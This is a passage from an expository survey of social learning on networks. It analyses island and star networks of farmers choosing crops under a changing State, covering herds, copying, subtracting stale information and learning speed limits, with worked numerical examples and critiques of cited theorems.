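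The sizes of the islands therefore matter. If one large island holds most of the agents, a single message can correct most of the population while agents on many small islands continue to grow the other crop, so μ can be close to 1 even when p is small. The proposition does not prove that S will then be high, since the news also has to reach the large island in time, but it does show why equal islands are a poor choice.

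### Semi-isolated groups in other models

Other researchers have found that partly separated groups learn better than closely connected ones, even when the groups are equal in size. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) reports this result in a simulated organisation of 280 people. Each person holds 100 beliefs about a reality that never changes, and starts with links to six others in the same subgroup. In each period, people adopt the majority view on each question among the contacts who are doing better than they are, with probability 0.3.

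Fang and colleagues varied the share of links that ran at random between subgroups, and averaged 100 runs of each version. Organisations with about 10% of such links ended up with the most accurate beliefs. Those with a larger share learned faster but settled on less accurate beliefs, because everyone's beliefs became alike before the best ideas had spread. Nearly isolated subgroups learned the slowest and finished with the worst results.

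The villages have only one question to answer, so they do not get this benefit. In the simulated organisation, one subgroup may be right about some questions and another about others, so keeping them apart for a time preserves ideas that people can later combine. A village that grows the better of two crops gains nothing from a village that grows the worse one, except a warning when the State changes. The organisation also has to learn about its reality only once, so a slow start does not harm its long-run results.

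In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and Marshall (2021) studied a case in which the best option does change. A swarm of robots had to agree on the best option currently available around them. The swarm adapted better to changes when the robots had a shorter communication range and therefore fewer links. This result held both in simulations and in experiments with 50 small robots called Kilobots.

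In this case fewer links help because the robots can also sense their surroundings. When a better option appears, a few robots near it can notice. If they hear from only a few others, the old majority is less likely to switch them back to the old option before they spread the news. The villages have no such source of information, so slower links only delay the spread of the next correction.

The formula for equal islands also assumes that a weak link can carry news again immediately after each use. If there is a back-off period after each use instead, two villages that disagree may have no usable link between them, so both crops can stay in use through many more payoff shocks. Islands can then do better than the formula predicts.

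## A star: one large group with weakly linked outsiders

Equal islands do badly because each message corrects only one small village. Suppose instead that most of the district's farmers live in a town and form one component. Some hermits farm alone in the hills, each with a weak link to one person in town. When a hermit who grows the better crop talks to that person, the whole town switches at once. The network is a star with the town as its core and the hermits as its leaves.

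With λ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 10, a thousand equal villages have an S of 0.503. At the same rates, a large town with a thousand hermits grows the better crop about 65% of the time. That rises to about 99% if the weak links fire very quickly but have a long back-off period afterwards. In both cases, the hermits do much worse than the town.

### Why a star is the best shape

Acemoglu and colleagues define a star with n agents and m components as a core of n − m + 1 agents and m − 1 leaves. Their Theorem 4 makes two claims about it:

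- For any network there is a star with the same number of agents and at least as high an S. This holds in the limit as ε goes to 0, when weak links are either always usable (φ → ∞) or hardly ever usable twice (φ → 0).
- If φ is much smaller than λ and λ is much smaller than γ, the S of a star approaches 1 as the number of agents and the number of leaves both grow without limit, provided that the leaves become a vanishing share of the population.

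The proof of the first claim deals mainly with links that are always usable. It starts from the lemma in the discussion of equal islands. For every k, all weakly connected networks with m components spend the same share of time with exactly k components right. The lemma also holds when the components differ in size, because each firing still corrects exactly one component.

If the average number of right components is fixed, S can rise only if agents move into the components that are right most often. Suppose three villages of 100 farmers each are right 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, so that S is 0.5. If all but one farmer in each of the other two villages moved to the first, and the percentages stayed the same, S would be almost 0.6.

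The percentages may change, because trembles hit agents at random, so a bigger village gets more trembles. Acemoglu and colleagues assert that the growing component will be right at least as often as before, but do not show it. The claim holds in a star, where a tremble in the core corrects the core at once, while a leaf's discovery reaches the core only when a weak link fires.

The last step is to place the weak links so that the large group is right as often as possible. When the large group is wrong in a diverse state, a message can correct it only if it travels over a link attached to that group. In a star, every weak link is attached to the large group, so the first message always corrects it. Suppose there are only two outsiders, γ = λ, and a tremble in the large group has just started a disagreement. If both outsiders are linked to the large group, the group is wrong for 25% of the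 time until everyone agrees. If the second outsider is linked only to the first, the group is wrong for 30% of that time, because the second outsider's news has to go through the first.

Let P be the share of time that the core is right, and K the average number of right components. When the core is right along with k − 1 leaves, n − m + k agents are right. When it is wrong and k leaves are right, only those k agents are. So

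S = [(n − m)P + K]/n.

K is the same for every layout of the weak links, and the star gives the highest P.

The proof covers the opposite case, φ → 0, in a few lines and is less convincing there. If each weak link works only once, in the long run only trembles produce new information. A core with leaves then does worse than a single component, because the core and the leaves no longer learn of each other's discoveries. The theorem still holds only because its definition of a star allows m = 1, which is a core with no leaves.

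### How often the core is right

Theorem 4 does not specify how large S is for a star of a given size. The figures below follow from the rates in the model but do not appear in the paper. They assume that weak links are always usable and that farmers in town outnumber hermits by so much that practically every tremble happens in town.

Suppose everyone grows wheat although maize is better. When someone in town trembles, the town switches to maize while the L hermits still grow wheat. The disagreement lasts L/γ on average, by the same calculation as for L + 1 equal villages.

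During this time the town goes from right to wrong at rate λ/2, when the State changes. It goes from wrong to right at rate λ/2 + γ, because the State can change back and any weak link that fires while the town is wrong corrects it. The disagreement starts with the town right and ends with everyone right, so the town switches equally often in each direction. It is therefore wrong for a share λ/(2(γ + λ)) of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 10, this is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

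Once everyone agrees, the district waits for the next useful tremble, which takes 2/ε + 2/λ on average, and the town is right for only slightly more than half of that wait. Over the whole cycle,

P = 1/2 + [1/λ + L/(2(γ + λ))] / [2/ε + 2/λ + L/γ].

For λ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 10, the results are:

| Hermits (L) | Average length of a disagreement | Share of time in diverse states | Town right | Each hermit right |
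|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 33% | 65% | 50.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 83% | 88% | 50.1% |

The town makes nearly all its mistakes while everyone agrees. With 1,000 hermits, it is wrong about 35% of the time, and only 1.5 of those 35 percentage points come from diverse states. More hermits help mainly by making disagreements last longer.

The town does well only if a disagreement lasts much longer than the wait for a useful tremble, so L must be large compared with 2γ/ε, which is 2,000 here. If trembles become rarer and the network stays the same, the advantage disappears. With 10,000 hermits, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the town's share of time on the better crop from 88% to 52%, and in the limit as ε goes to 0, S is 1/2.

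The order of the limits matters. If ε goes to 0 first, as in the first claim of Theorem 4, S approaches 1/2 on every network, and the star is best only in that its S exceeds 1/2 by the most. With 1,000 hermits and γ = 10, the town's excess over 1/2 when ε is tiny is about 46 times that of a single component, but still small. If ε stays fixed and the number of hermits grows, S can be high.

Faster weak links correct the town sooner after the State changes, but they also let the hermits learn sooner what the town is growing. With γ = 10, only one message in 22 corrects the town. Each of the others leads a hermit to grow what the town grows, which reduces the diversity that the town will need later. The best γ for the town is about √(ελL/2), which is about 2.2 with 1,000 hermits. The town is then right 74% of the time, compared with only 53% at γ = 100.

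In a district of fixed size, each extra hermit also leaves one farmer fewer in town. These are the best numbers of hermits when γ = 10:

| Farmers in the district | Best number of hermits | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 440 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | about 2,900 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | about 43,000 | 0.92 |

A small population has to choose between having too few outsiders to keep both actions in use and having too few people in the large group to benefit. The recommendation to keep outsiders a small share of the population is therefore sound only for very large populations, unless there is a back-off period.

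### What the back-off period adds

Suppose γ is so large that any usable link between farmers who grow different crops fires almost immediately. If the links are always usable, the hermits hardly help. After a useful tremble in town, every hermit hears the news before the State has time to change, so the district has to wait for another tremble. The town is right 50.5% of the time, the same as without hermits.

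A back-off period changes this. Suppose a hermit has just switched to maize after hearing from the town that it is better. The State then changes, and the town learns from someone else that wheat is better. The hermit keeps growing maize because its link to the town is still in its back-off period. Maize is the worse crop for now, but when it becomes the better one again, the hermit will already be growing it and can tell the town once the link is usable.

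The back-off period helps because it delays a hermit's next correction until after the State has had time to change. Acemoglu and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation. They worry that without a back-off period, a leaf that had trembled would soon be picked again to pass on its news. But once a link has fired, the two farmers at its ends agree, and under the model's rules the link cannot fire again until one of them changes crops.

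To find how many hermits are wrong at any time, let r = φ/λ and suppose for now that the town is almost always right. A hermit can then be in one of three situations:

- Right, with a usable link. When the State changes and the town switches, this hermit's link fires at once. The hermit switches too, and the link enters its back-off period.
- Right, with a link in its back-off period. The link becomes usable at rate φ. If the State changes first, at rate λ/2, the hermit becomes wrong.
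- Wrong, with a link in its back-off period. When the period ends, at rate φ, the link fires and the hermit switches to the better crop. The State can also change first, at rate λ/2, and make the hermit right.

Let a be the share of hermits who are right and whose links are in a back-off period. In the long run as many hermits must enter each situation as leave it, so a share 2ra are right with usable links and a share a/(1 + 2r) are wrong. The three shares add up to 1, and the share of hermits who are wrong is therefore

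w = 1/((1 + 2r)² + 1).

At r = 0.1, when the average back-off period is ten times as long as the average time between payoff shocks, this share is 41%. Another 49% are right but cannot pass anything on yet, and the remaining 10% are right and have usable links.

When the State changes, the town becomes wrong and those 41% become right. Each of them can correct the town as soon as the back-off period ends, so news reaches the town at rate φwL. With λ = 1 and 100 hermits, this is about four times per unit of time. The town is wrong for a share of roughly

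(1/2)/(1 + rwL)

of the time. It is right about 90% of the time with 100 hermits and 99% with 1,000. These are approximations, because w varies around its average and the formula for it assumes that the town is always right, but neither effect is large at r = 0.1.

An intermediate back-off period works best. At r = 0.01, almost half of the hermits are wrong at any time, which preserves plenty of diversity, but their links are so rarely usable that 100 hermits keep the town right only about 66% of the time.

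At r = 1 the formula for w gives 10%, or about 100 dissenters among 1,000 hermits, but the number varies a great deal. Just after the State changes and the town has adjusted, about 300 hermits are wrong, and they switch one by one as their back-off periods end. About one time in 20, the last of them switches before the State changes again. Everyone then agrees, and by the time the next useful tremble comes, most links are usable again and the news goes straight to all the hermits. The town spends most of its time waiting for trembles and does little better than choosing at random. With r = 0.1 and 100 hermits, the chance that the last dissenter switches before the State next changes is less than one in a million.

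Trembles are still needed to start the process. Everyone begins on the same crop, and a single useful tremble moves the whole district to the better one. Diversity becomes established only if another useful tremble occurs while some hermits' links are still in their back-off periods. With ε = 0.01, this typically takes several hundred units of time. After that, both crops stay in use for so long that the start has almost no effect on the long-run average.

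With r = 0.1 and very fast links, a district of 10,000 farmers does best with about 500 hermits, which gives an S of about 0.96. Without a back-off period and with γ = 10, the highest S is 0.69, with 2,900 hermits.

The second claim in Theorem 4, that S can approach 1, relies on a similar combination of fast links and long back-off periods. Acemoglu and colleagues let γ grow in proportion to √m × λ while φ shrinks in proportion to λ/m^(1/4). They argue that a weak link will then almost certainly fire between one payoff shock and the next and correct the core. S must be at least the core's share of the population times the chance that the core is right, and both go to 1. (The core's share is (n − m + 1)/n. The paper prints m below the line instead of n, which would give a number that grows without limit.)

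The argument leaves out that a weak link can fire only if the network is in a diverse state. Suppose there are about 10,000 hermits and λ = 1, so that γ = 100 and φ = 0.1. In a diverse state, the chance that a link fires before the next payoff shock is 100/101. But if the links were always usable and ε were 0.01, everyone would agree roughly two-thirds of the time, and the town would be right only 67% of the time. With the back-off period, diversity lasts much longer and the town is right about 99% of the time.

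Keeping ε fixed as m grows is enough to complete the proof. The average wait in a uniform state then stays the same while disagreements become longer and longer, so the share of time in uniform states goes to 0. If ε went to 0 first, everyone would agree almost all the time, however long the back-off period, and S would be 1/2.

### Patient farmers

The farmers in these calculations never plant a crop just to see how it does. According to Theorem 5, they would not do so even if they cared about the future, provided that β, the weight they give to a payoff one tick of the clock later, is small enough:

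β < τd_min/(2 + τd_max).

The proof looks at an agent who has no idea which action is better and whose neighbours are all playing the same one. By trying the other action, the agent loses a network payoff of at least τd_min at this tick. In return it learns the State, and the proof assumes that this knowledge is worth at most 1 + τd_max at every later tick. The agent therefore does not experiment if

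τd_min > (1 + τd_max) × β/(1 − β).

Solving this for β gives β < τd_min/(1 + τd_min + τd_max), which differs slightly from the printed condition. The printed condition follows only if τd_min is at most 1. This holds in any network whose components move as one, so the mistake doesn't matter for those networks.

In a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the corrected bound on β never exceeds 1/2, so the mistake does affect another claim by Acemoglu and colleagues. They say that a large enough τ brings the bound close to 1, so that the theorem covers very patient agents. With such a large τ, nobody ever leaves the first crop, so S is 1/2 whether or not the theorem holds.

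The bound is 0 for a star because of its hermits. When τ = 0, it is also 0 for every other network, including a single component with only strong links. The low S of such a component therefore depends on its members either being short-sighted or caring enough about matching one another.

A hermit does in fact have good reason to experiment. Suppose a hermit last learned the State a time s ago and expects no other news soon. Growing the other crop for one tick costs e^(−λs) on average, which is small when the information is old. The hermit then knows the State, and this raises the chance of being right at later ticks. Adding up the expected gains at those ticks, each weighted by the appropriate power of β, gives

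(1/2)(1 − e^(−λs)) × β/(1 + λ − β).

With λ = 1 and β = 1/3, the trial becomes worthwhile once the hermit has heard nothing for about 2.4 units of time. With β = 0.9, the hermit waits only about 1.2 units. For any β above 0, the trial becomes worthwhile after some delay.

Patient hermits would make the star work better. If each of 100 hermits with β = 1/3 tried the other crop at the first tick after 2.4 units of silence, they would make about 30 trials per unit of time, whereas trembles occur once per hundred units. The town would no longer depend on trembles, because a hermit who found the better crop could pass the news on as soon as the weak link was usable. Townspeople with enough neighbours to match might never experiment. This supports the idea of a star whose leaves experiment, but the formulas for S above would no longer apply.

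Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, studied a monopolist that does not know the demand curve, which switches at random times. The monopolist's best policy is either to experiment a great deal and track demand well, or to experiment moderately and track it badly, depending on how heavily it discounts the future and how often demand switches. The best policy jumps between the two, so a slightly less patient monopolist may experiment much less. If hermits behave the same way, a small change in their patience could greatly affect how well the town is informed.

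### Who bears the cost of diversity

Short-sighted hermits lose out without choosing to. They are slow to hear the news, so they grow the worse crop more often than the town does. The town benefits when the State later changes in favour of the crop the hermits are growing. With 1,000 hermits, always-usable links and γ = 10, the town grows the better crop 65% of the time and each hermit 50.3%. With very fast links and r = 0.1, the figures are 99% and about 59%.

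The difference in payoffs is larger than these figures show, because S leaves out the network payoff. A hermit gets no network payoff because he has no strongly linked neighbours. A farmer in town gets τ for each neighbour, up to a total that can be as high as 1, which equals the difference between the better and the worse crop.

So a hermit who can move to town, or talk to someone there every day, would benefit from doing so. In the first example, one hermit who turned the weak link into a strong one would be right 65% of the time instead of 50.3%. The other hermits would have the same reason to do this, but if all 1,000 did, the district would become a single component and everyone would be right 50.5% of the time. The former hermits would have gained almost nothing, and the town would have lost its advantage. A star may therefore be the best network for the population even though its members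 would not maintain it.

The town could afford to pay people to stay in the hills. Suppose the town has 10,000 farmers and there are 100 hermits, with very fast links and r = 0.1. One more hermit raises the share of time that the town is right by about 0.08 percentage points. That is worth nearly 8 units of payoff per unit of time to the town as a whole, while the hermit gives up only about 0.3, plus any network payoff. But each townsperson benefits whether or not they contribute, so everyone would prefer that somebody else paid.

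This is a form of free riding, and it also arises when payoffs never change. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) considers people who choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. Someone who watches the others and leaves the experimenting to them can keep their own total loss from choosing worse options below a fixed limit, however long the process goes on. In a star, the town benefits similarly from watching the hermits, although short-sighted hermits don't experiment on purpose.

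Experiments on how people form networks give some reason to doubt that unequal stars form on their own. *Optimal Networks with Accumulative Costs and Bidirectional Communication* (2026) describes a star in which one agent pays for all the links and the others get information through them. No agent can gain by changing only its own links, so in theory the star could last. Yet it never emerged in experiments by Falk and Kosfeld (2003), which the paper cites.

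In another experiment, *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (2024), participants paid for links and also chose a costly effort that benefited their direct neighbours. The star never formed, even in the versions of the game where it was an equilibrium. Both experiments resemble the town and its hermits in that some members would have to accept a worse position than others, but neither is a close match. The centre of each star was a single person, the links were not slow, and in the star that Falk and Kosfeld looked for, the centre bore the cost, not the outsiders.

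The cost would be lower if some farmers had their own reasons to grow the less popular crop. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone has the same preferences, and they suggest studying differences in preferences next because they would add diversity. For example, a farmer whose soil suits maize may keep growing it even when wheat earns everyone else more. Through a weak link to that farmer, the town would occasionally learn what maize earns, and the farmer would give up nothing by growing it.

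## Agents who also receive private signals

The hermits in a star network help the town because they keep the less popular crop in use. Giving each farmer a yearly soil test might seem a simpler remedy. If each test identifies the better crop 90% of the time, a farmer who follows it and ignores everyone else does far better than the near-random result for a town without tests. A thousand farmers who pooled their test results would almost never be wrong.

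In most models with private signals, such as a farmer's own test result, agents see what their neighbours do but not what they earn, so comparing two neighbours no longer shows which action is better. Others can learn about the test result only from the crop the farmer plants, and they learn nothing about it if the farmer follows the crowd regardless of the result.

### Why herds end

Suppose farmers choose a crop one after another, once each. Each farmer sees all the earlier choices and has a private test that is right with probability p = 0.75. A farmer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows the test. If the first two farmers plant maize, both of their tests must have favoured it, and the odds are 9 to 1 that maize is better. A third farmer whose test favours wheat still faces odds of 3 to 1 for maize, so the third farmer plants maize whatever the test shows. The fourth farmer therefore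 learns nothing from the third's choice, and every later farmer is in the same position. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) first described this pattern, called a herd or informational cascade. If which crop is better never changes, the herd lasts forever. When wheat is better, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the first two farmers start a herd on maize.

Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, let the better crop change with probability x between one farmer's choice and the next, which corresponds to a payoff shock with probability 2x. No new information comes out during a herd, so the shared belief q that maize is better sinks towards 1/2:

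next q = (1 − x)q + x(1 − q).

Each step multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2x. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues a belief also sinks towards 1/2 in this way, but nobody switches because nothing tips it any further. Here the next soil test can do so. Once q has fallen to p, a farmer whose test favours wheat plants wheat again, so every herd ends even if no news arrives from outside. It can contain no more than

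log(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / log(1 − 2x)

farmers. With p = 0.75 and x = 0.01, the longest possible herd is 23 farmers. With x = 0.1 it is two. Better tests also shorten herds: at p = 0.9 and x = 0.01, the limit is nine.

If the State changes often enough, herds don't start at all. A run of tests in favour of maize raises q, but each possible change of the State pulls it back, and q can rise above p only if x is less than p(1 − p). For p = 0.75 the threshold is about 0.19. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, nobody herds on a single crop when x is 1/4 or more, however good or bad the tests are. (If the State changes almost every time, farmers can instead herd on switching back and forth.)

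A herd can end without a change of crop. When q has just fallen to 0.75, the next test favours maize with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 63%, in which case a new herd on maize begins. Otherwise the farmer plants wheat, and the evidence is evenly balanced again.

*The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World* (2022) proves that, in the long run, crops change more often than the State, even though farmers in a herd ignore their tests. Tests are sometimes wrong, so farmers also switch crops when the State has not changed, and these needless switches outnumber the changes that herds prevent. The farmers are fully rational and want only to match the State.

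### Why copying adds so little

A farmer who can copy a neighbour may not bother to test. Levy and colleagues study a very large population in which new farmers choose a crop each season. Each sees what a few randomly chosen farmers grew the season before, then decides whether to pay for a test.

Suppose the better crop pays 1 and the other 0, and a test that is right 90% of the time costs 0.05. A farmer who tests earns 0.85 on average. If copying one farmer earned more than that, nobody would test, and crops would soon have no connection with the State. If it earned less, everybody would test. So when the State changes rarely, just enough farmers test to make copying worth 0.85 as well. With x = 0.01 this takes about 14% of them. Farmers then plant the better crop 85.7% of the time, and by the next season a copied crop is right 85% of the time. The average payoff, after paying for tests,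 is 0.85, exactly what it would be if nobody could see anybody else. (If the State changes more than once in 16 seasons, copying is worth less than 0.85 even when everybody tests, so everybody does.)

Seeing two farmers rather than one does not necessarily help. If every newcomer tested after seeing two different crops and copied after seeing the same crop twice, the less common crop would die out. Suppose a small share of farmers grow it. About twice that share of newcomers see one of each crop and test. If the less common crop is better, 90% of them plant it, and its share grows by a factor of 1.8. If it is worse, only 10% plant it, and its share falls to 0.2 of what it was. One good season and one bad season together leave 0.36 of the original share. Since good and bad seasons are equally common in the long run, everyone ends up growing the same crop regardless of which is better, and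 copying becomes worthless.

In equilibrium, therefore, some farmers who see the same crop twice must also test, and the average payoff is again 0.85. If some test results are clear and others vague, two observations can leave farmers worse off than one.

When farmers take larger samples and the State changes very rarely, nearly everyone grows the same crop at any given time. After the State changes, they keep growing the old crop for a while and then switch within a short time. Levy and colleagues find that if farmers sample last season's crops, a sample of size n is no better than a single observation as long as n²p(1 − p) is below 1 (they set aside some odd equilibria that they cannot rule out). This condition holds for samples of up to three when p = 0.9 and up to ten when p = 0.99. In the p = 0.9 case, the population spends 15% of its time agreed on the wrong crop.

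More accurate tests make the problem worse because they more often give the same result. Nearly everyone who tests plants the same crop, so few farmers are growing the other one when the State changes. Less accurate tests preserve some disagreement. Levy and colleagues construct a case with samples of three and tests that are right at most two-thirds of the time, in which farmers do strictly better than they would alone. So if a test becomes more accurate and more expensive by the same amount, farmers can end up worse off.

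A planner who could tell each farmer when to test would do much better. If the state changes very rarely, only a tiny share of farmers would need to test for the population to be right nearly all the time. The farmers fall short because each tests only when testing benefits them personally, although the crop they plant afterwards also informs others.

### Stale news and how to subtract it

A farmer who chooses between two crops reveals very little of what he knows. Suppose instead that farmers choose a sowing date, that the best date drifts from year to year, and that a farmer's loss is the square of the number of days by which he misses it. Each farmer sows on the date he expects to be best, and anyone who sees that date learns his exact estimate, although old information can still hinder learning.

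Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, model a quantity of this kind. Measured from its long-run average, the best date in year t is

θ_t = ρθ_(t−1) + ν_t

where ρ is the part of last year's value that persists and ν_t is a random, normally distributed change. Farmer i receives a private signal s_(i,t), equal to θ_t plus an error, and sees the dates a_(j,t−1) on which the neighbours sowed last year. Some farmers have better signals than others. The best estimate is a weighted sum:

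a_(i,t) = w_i s_(i,t) + Σ W_ij ρ a_(j,t−1)

with the sum running over the neighbours j. To find the weights, treat the signal and each neighbour's date as separate estimates of θ_t, and put the variances and covariances of their errors in a matrix C. The row of weights is then

1ᵀC⁻¹ / (1ᵀC⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The weights add up to 1. For two estimates with error variances V₁ and V₂ and covariance K, the first gets the weight (V₂ − K)/(V₁ + V₂ − 2K), so an estimate counts for more if its error is small. It can even get a negative weight if its error overlaps heavily with that of a better estimate. The errors in the neighbours' dates depend on the weights that the neighbours use, which depend on their own neighbours' weights, and so on. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that there is always a set of weights, the same every year, that is best for each farmer given everyone else's.

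For example, suppose ρ = 1 and the best date typically moves by 10 days a year. When Anna and Ben sowed last spring, they knew the best date from the year before, and each had a test for last year's date. Anna's test is typically off by 5 days and Ben's by 20. By the formula, Anna gave her test a weight of 0.8 and the old date 0.2, while Ben gave his test 0.2 and the old date 0.8. Suppose the best date was day 100 in the earlier year and day 110 last year, and both tests were exactly right. Then Anna sowed on day 108 and Ben on day 102.

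A newcomer sees these two dates but knows neither the 100 nor the 110. If the newcomer knows how Anna and Ben weigh their evidence, there are two equations:

108 = 0.8 × last year's date + 0.2 × the old date

102 = 0.2 × last year's date + 0.8 × the old date

Solving for last year's date gives (4 × 108 − 102)/3 = 110. Ben's date gets a negative weight because it consists mostly of old information, which the newcomer wants to remove from Anna's date. If Ben had had a test like Anna's, he would also have sowed on day 108, and the newcomer could not have separated the old date from the new.

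Tests are usually inexact, and subtraction magnifies their errors. With only one Anna and one Ben, subtracting leaves the newcomer's estimate of last year's date typically off by 5.5 days. The best weights in this case, 0.94 on Anna and 0.06 on Ben, reduce the error to 4.4 days, hardly better than copying Anna. With a hundred farmers like Anna and a hundred like Ben, the test errors nearly cancel within each group. The best weights are then 1.33 on the average of Anna's group and −0.33 on the average of Ben's, and the typical error is only about half a day. If all two hundred had Anna's better test, the typical error would be 2 days, and adding more of them would not reduce it below that.

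Dasaratha and colleagues prove a general version of this for large random networks. If every farmer has many neighbours with at least two different qualities of signal, there is an equilibrium in which the variance of everyone's error about last year's date shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the population n grows, the fastest rate possible with the available information. If all signals are equally good and everyone sees everyone, the error does not shrink to zero as the population grows. Even if farmers see different neighbours, when signals are equally good, some share of farmers learn at a slower rate than they would if signal quality varied, and that share does not shrink to zero as the network grows.

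The loss can be large when private signals are poor. Suppose everyone sees everyone in a very large population, ρ is close to 1, the date typically moves by 10 days a year, and tests are typically off by 100 days. The paper's equations imply that farmers are typically off by about 26 days if the tests are all equally good, but by only about 10 if half of them are somewhat worse. In some cases, spoiling a single farmer's test is enough to improve everyone's estimates, including that farmer's, because the farmer then relies almost entirely on old news, which everyone else can subtract.

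To do this, the farmers have to know how good their neighbours' signals are and how far the neighbours' errors overlap, although they could estimate the overlaps from past years' records, much as in an ordinary regression. Farmers who treat their neighbours' dates as independent evidence never give any of them a negative weight. Dasaratha and colleagues show that without negative weights nobody's error shrinks to zero, as long as everyone gives others' dates at least some minimum weight. When the state is fixed, by contrast, simple averaging can work very well in a large population, because old information is as useful as new information.

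### A speed limit when the State is fixed

If the better crop never changes, every test a farmer has ever made remains useful. Farmers who test every year all eventually learn which crop is better, and the network can affect only how soon. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, consider farmers who make a new test each year, see which crops their neighbours planted in all earlier years, and then plant. When the number of years t is large, the probability that a farmer plants the wrong crop is roughly e^(−rt), where r is the speed of learning.

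With tests that are right 90% of the time, a farmer alone learns at a speed of about 0.51. If n farmers share their test results, they learn n times as fast. If they see only one another's crops, their speed is at most twice the largest amount by which a single test can change the logarithm of the odds. Here that limit is 2 ln 9, or about 4.4. So a thousand farmers who watch each other's fields learn more slowly than ten who share their results, and at least 99% of the information in their tests is wasted. The limit is the same for a ring, a complete graph or any other network in which information can travel along the links from everyone to everyone. It also holds however patient the farmers are.

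The proof starts from the fact that a farmer can always copy a neighbour. In the long run, therefore, nobody learns more slowly than the people they watch, and in a connected network everyone learns at the same speed. Suppose this speed were above M. A farmer's own tests add at most ln 9, or about 2.2, to the logarithm of the odds each year. The evidence from the neighbours' crops would grow so much faster that the farmer would eventually plant what it favours, whatever the tests showed. But the neighbours would be doing the same, so their crops would no longer reveal anything about their tests, and the evidence from crops would stop growing. This contradicts the assumption that everyone learns faster than M. The farmers must therefore learn slowly enough that their own tests still affect what they plant.

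This limit applies to the distant future, and a large crowd may learn a lot in its first year if all its members see each other. Huang and colleagues also calculated the first ten periods exactly for short-sighted agents on a long line, where each sees one neighbour on either side. In every period, these agents were right less often than people in a group of five who share their signals.

Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, lowers the limit and shows that self-interest is not what causes it. For a test that is right with probability p, the new limit is

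(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9 this limit is about 1.76, less than the learning speed of four farmers who share their results. The limit applies to the slowest learner under any rules of behaviour, including rules a planner designs for the good of the whole population. In equilibrium everyone learns at the same speed, so the limit applies to everyone.

Even a planner faces a conflict between having farmers plant the better crop and having their choices reveal their test results to neighbours. To make almost no mistakes when wheat is better, each farmer must keep growing wheat when all the neighbours do, even after a run of tests that favour maize. But farmers don't know which crop is better, so they must follow the same rule when it is maize, and there is then some chance that everyone grows wheat forever. To prevent this, farmers have to act on their tests more often, which sometimes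 leads them to abandon the better crop.

The limit applies only to the slowest learner, so a planner willing to sacrifice some farmers can do much better for the rest. In Brandl's example, every second farmer plants whatever their latest test favours, and the others watch them. In a district of a thousand, the 500 watchers learn 500 times as fast as a farmer alone, while the other 500 stay wrong 10% of the time forever. If only 20 farmers acted on their latest tests, the other 980 could still learn 20 times as fast as they would alone.

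Brandl also finds rules that bring everyone close to the limit in a large network. When everyone sees everyone, the rule is for each farmer to follow the accumulated results of their own tests if these are decisive, and otherwise to plant last year's most popular crop. At p = 0.75, farmers using this rule learn nearly four times as fast as they would alone. The rule is not an equilibrium, because any one farmer would learn faster by always following the majority.

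Two changes to the model can raise or remove the limit. If farmers also see their neighbours' test results, the limit rises in proportion to the size of the largest neighbourhood, so in that case the shape of the network does matter. The limit can disappear if each crop can be planted in two equally good ways, such as in rows or in squares. Farmers could then plant the crop they believe is better and use the pattern to report the result of their latest test.

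### A star with one farmer at its centre

Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, ask which network is best for the focal agent, the last farmer to choose a crop. The State is fixed, and the farmers choose in turn, once each. The network determines which earlier choices each farmer sees. In their star, the focal agent sees everyone else's choice and the others see none. In the complete network, every farmer sees all the earlier choices.

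Suppose three farmers each have a test that is right 90% of the time, and a farmer whose evidence is evenly balanced always plants wheat. In the star, the first two follow their tests, so the third in effect sees all three results and is right 97.2% of the time. In the complete network, the second farmer sometimes copies the first whatever their own test shows, so the third can't infer that test's result and is right only 93.6% of the time. The second farmer is right 90% of the time in both networks, so seeing the first farmer's choice doesn't improve their accuracy.

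The complete network can do better than the star if a few tests are conclusive. Suppose that when maize is better, one test in ten proves it. If the first farmer plants wheat and the second, having seen this, plants maize, the third knows that the second had proof. In the star, the second farmer would also plant maize after an ordinary favourable test, so the third could not tell whether the second had proof. In the example from Noguchi and colleagues, the third farmer is right about 77.1% of the time in the complete network and 76.6% in the star.

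Their main theorem is that some combination of signals and initial beliefs makes a given network strictly better for the focal agent than every other network if and only if the focal agent sees everyone who chose earlier. The links among the others can form any pattern, so the theorem does not favour the star in general. They also prove that the star beats every other network for some signals with only two possible results. For the case where some tests are conclusive and the rest are not, they compare networks in which a first group of farmers act alone and every later farmer sees all the earlier choices. The star is best when conclusive tests are rare. As conclusive tests become more common, the best number of farmers acting alone falls until the complete network is best, and it falls sooner if the ordinary tests are less accurate.

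This star shares little more than its name with the star formed by a town and its hermits. Its centre is one farmer who chooses once, whereas the town is a large component. The outer farmers see nobody, and they help because their choices are independent evidence about a fixed State. The hermits have no evidence of their own and help only because they are slow to copy the town.

The two stars also differ in who benefits. With a thousand farmers and tests that are right 90% of the time, the focal agent is almost certain to be right, but the other 999 are right only 90% of the time. In the complete network a herd soon forms, and farmers are right about 94% of the time on average, so average welfare is higher than in the star. Both networks do worse than one in which the first eleven farmers act alone and everyone else sees all the earlier choices. There the average is about 99.9%, because the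 majority of eleven independent tests is almost never wrong. As with the town and its hermits, a few farmers do worse than the rest and a large group benefits. If the State could change, though, the eleven tests would go out of date, and some farmers would have to keep ignoring others' choices.

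## Fixed but noisy payoffs: lines, rings, complete graphs and a group everyone watches

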